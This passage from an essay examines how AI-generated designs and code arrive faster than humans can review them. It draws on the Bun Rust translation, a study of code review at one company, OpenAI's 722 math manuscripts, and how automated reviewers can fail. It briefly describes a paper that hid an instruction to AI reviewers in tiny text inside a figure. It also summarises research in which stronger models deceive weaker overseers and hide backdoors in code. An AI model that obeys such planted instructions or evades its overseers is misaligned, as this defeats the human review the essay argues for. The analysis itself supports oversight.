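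Designers can make a machine easier to check by limiting where it can act. If a molecular machine is sealed inside a factory, reviewers could concentrate on what goes in, what comes out and whether the seal holds, as with Nordmann's closed boxes. They would have to consider every place a self-copying machine might reach if it were released into the air.

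## When designs arrive faster than people can review them

Reviewers can lose control of a technology if designs arrive faster than they can read them, even if every machine-made design comes with an explanation they can follow. The speed of design is therefore a separate limit on oversight from how hard the designs are to understand.

### How quickly a backlog grows

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected automated systems to do engineering far faster than people. He noted that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and suggested that a brain-like electronic device might think faster than a person by about the same factor. At that speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

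Yudkowsky and Soares give a lower figure of at least 10,000 times human speed. During a reviewer's eight-hour day, a machine that fast would do 80,000 hours of thinking, about as much as a person does in a 40-year career. Both figures are projections about machines that nobody has built. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine AIs doing design work hundreds of thousands of times faster than people, so they do not have a precise number in mind.

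A much smaller difference is enough to overwhelm reviewers. If *a* designs arrive each day and people can review only *r* of them, they can check a share of *r*/*a*, and the backlog grows each day by *a* − *r*. If ten designs arrive a day and people review four, they check 40 percent. After 100 days, 600 designs are waiting, and clearing them would take another 150 days even if no more arrived.

Faster design also puts pressure on review itself. Slow review limits what faster design can gain, just as slow experiments do. Sotala cites the general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *n* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

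1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If design takes 80 percent of a project's time and review takes 20 percent, designing 10,000 times faster makes the project only five times as fast. Review then takes up nearly all the remaining time, so anyone who wants to go faster has a strong reason to cut it.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Programmers already face this problem. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who works for Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests within 11 days.

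In a 2006 study of code review at Cisco, Jason Cohen found that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding faults. A person reading 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 167 working days to read 535,496 lines. The Rust version has since grown to about 780,000 lines, which would take 244 days. These estimates are optimistic, because Cohen advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so keeping up would have taken nearly 200 people reading at once at 400 lines an hour.

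Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he mostly checked whether the process was working. For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. He also ran Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks.

He reports 19 known faults that the old version did not have, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a single line both added a file to a list and checked the result. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the builds users receive, so the file was never added in those builds, although the developers' test builds worked normally.

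Anthropic put the new version into its programming tool Claude Code 34 days after Sumner merged it into Bun's main code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. Anthropic says its developers moved ten code packages to new languages in a month, so Bun is not an isolated case.

A translation is unusually easy to check because reviewers can compare it with a working original and reuse the original's tests. Reviewers of a new kind of molecular machine would have no original or existing tests to work from.

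### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. The researchers analysed 196,212 proposed changes. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

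At a company studied by He and colleagues, a developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21. The study attributes about a 1.5-fold increase to AI itself, but the exact figure is uncertain because the company did not assign the tools at random. The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

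| Share of changes that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |
| The company accepted | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 changes developers submitted before, they later submitted 310. People reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

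The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and the acceptance rate fell six points, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. Neither figure is strong evidence about quality. Lenient reviewers accept more changes, and developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but the researchers could not tell whether the faults were old or new. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out defects and maintenance problems that take longer to appear.

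Other research suggests that unread code is common elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most changes written by people working with AI are closed without explicit review. AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

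### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced a similar problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, to check a result, checking it would take about 50 times as long as producing it. A month may be too short, since experts typically review major results for months or years, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

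Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one undermined the other two. It also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

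The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

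OpenAI had made reviewers' work easier in August by publishing *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean proof for every result. The document is 249 pages long, but people mainly have to check the formal statements, as with seL4's specification.

Computers can also produce such proofs quickly. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. When a computer can do the checking, *r* can grow along with *a*. But engineers can rarely define a safe machine precisely enough for a computer to check it.

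### Deciding what to check

People who cannot check every design can start with the riskiest. Suppose 1,000 designs arrive each week, 20 of them have a serious fault, and people have time to review 100. If they choose at random, they will see two of the faulty designs on average. If they instead review the 100 with the highest risk scores, and those include 15 of the faulty designs, only five faulty designs will go unreviewed.

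However, someone has to decide what counts as risky, and that judgement is likely to be least reliable in an unfamiliar field. Midgley's refrigerants, for example, would have received a low risk score.

Reviewers can guard against a bad score by also checking some designs at random. If 100 random checks find no faults, reviewers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of all designs are faulty. That could still mean about 30 faulty designs among 1,000. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

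### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can work as fast as an automated designer, but the two may make the same mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's test did. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one fault in ten. If the second misses half the faults that the first misses, one in 20 gets past both, compared with one in 100 if their mistakes were unrelated.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported the same year that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

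Sumner's reviewers were copies of the model that had written the code. He kept their conversations separate from the author's and told them to look only for faults. This makes a reviewer less likely to simply accept the author's reasoning, but it doesn't give the reviewer knowledge that the model lacks. Bun's tests were a more independent check, because people had written most of them before the translation began.

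An author can also manipulate an automated reviewer. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes a published paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher retracted the paper.

Checking is harder still when the reviewer is weaker than the designer. In 2025 Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues studied this using games where one language model tried to deceive another. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system under review were 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a lead that would give a chess player an expected score of about 91 percent. Even with a chain of increasingly strong reviewers, the estimated success rate was 52 percent in debates and only 10 percent when the stronger model hid a back door in computer code.

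Companies have since released much stronger models, but these estimates depend on the gap in ability between reviewer and designer, which may not shrink as both improve. The results also suggest that the method of review matters. In another 2025 study, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately when two AI systems argued opposite sides than when one system advised them.

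### Waiting points and slower work

A regulator could require every design to wait until reviewers have approved it. This would be safer, but it would not speed up review, so the queue would keep growing. If ten designs arrive each day and reviewers finish four, a design submitted on day 100 waits about 150 days, and one submitted on day 200 waits about 300. Companies with waiting designs would press for exemptions.

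Designs won't sit in an endless queue for review if people may use them after a fixed delay, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. But the delay helps only if somebody uses it to look for faults, for example by trying the design on a small scale.

The remaining option is to slow the arrival of designs until reviewers can keep up. Engineers could still use an AI's speed by having it generate thousands of candidates, submit only the best few and put the rest of its effort into making those easier to check. Useful designs would arrive later, though, and a company that slows down alone may lose business to its competitors. Productivity targets like the one in He and colleagues' study discourage slowing down, because they count accepted changes without measuring how carefully anyone read them.

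### Where physical work sets the pace

Software spreads quickly because copying it costs almost nothing. Physical technologies take longer to make or test, which gives reviewers more time. An advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture, and clinical trials of a new drug usually take several years. Sotala points out that even digital minds designing ever faster computers might have to wait for someone to build those computers.

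These delays can greatly reduce the number of designs that people have to review. If an AI designs 10,000 proteins a day but a laboratory can make only 200 a week, safety reviewers can concentrate on those 200, but they have to review them before the laboratory makes anything that would be dangerous if it escaped. Reviewers would have less time if a superhuman AI needed as little physical testing as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

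A technology that copies itself could remove the manufacturing delay. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes algae as tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Reviewers would have to finish checking a machine that multiplied this fast before the first one left the laboratory.
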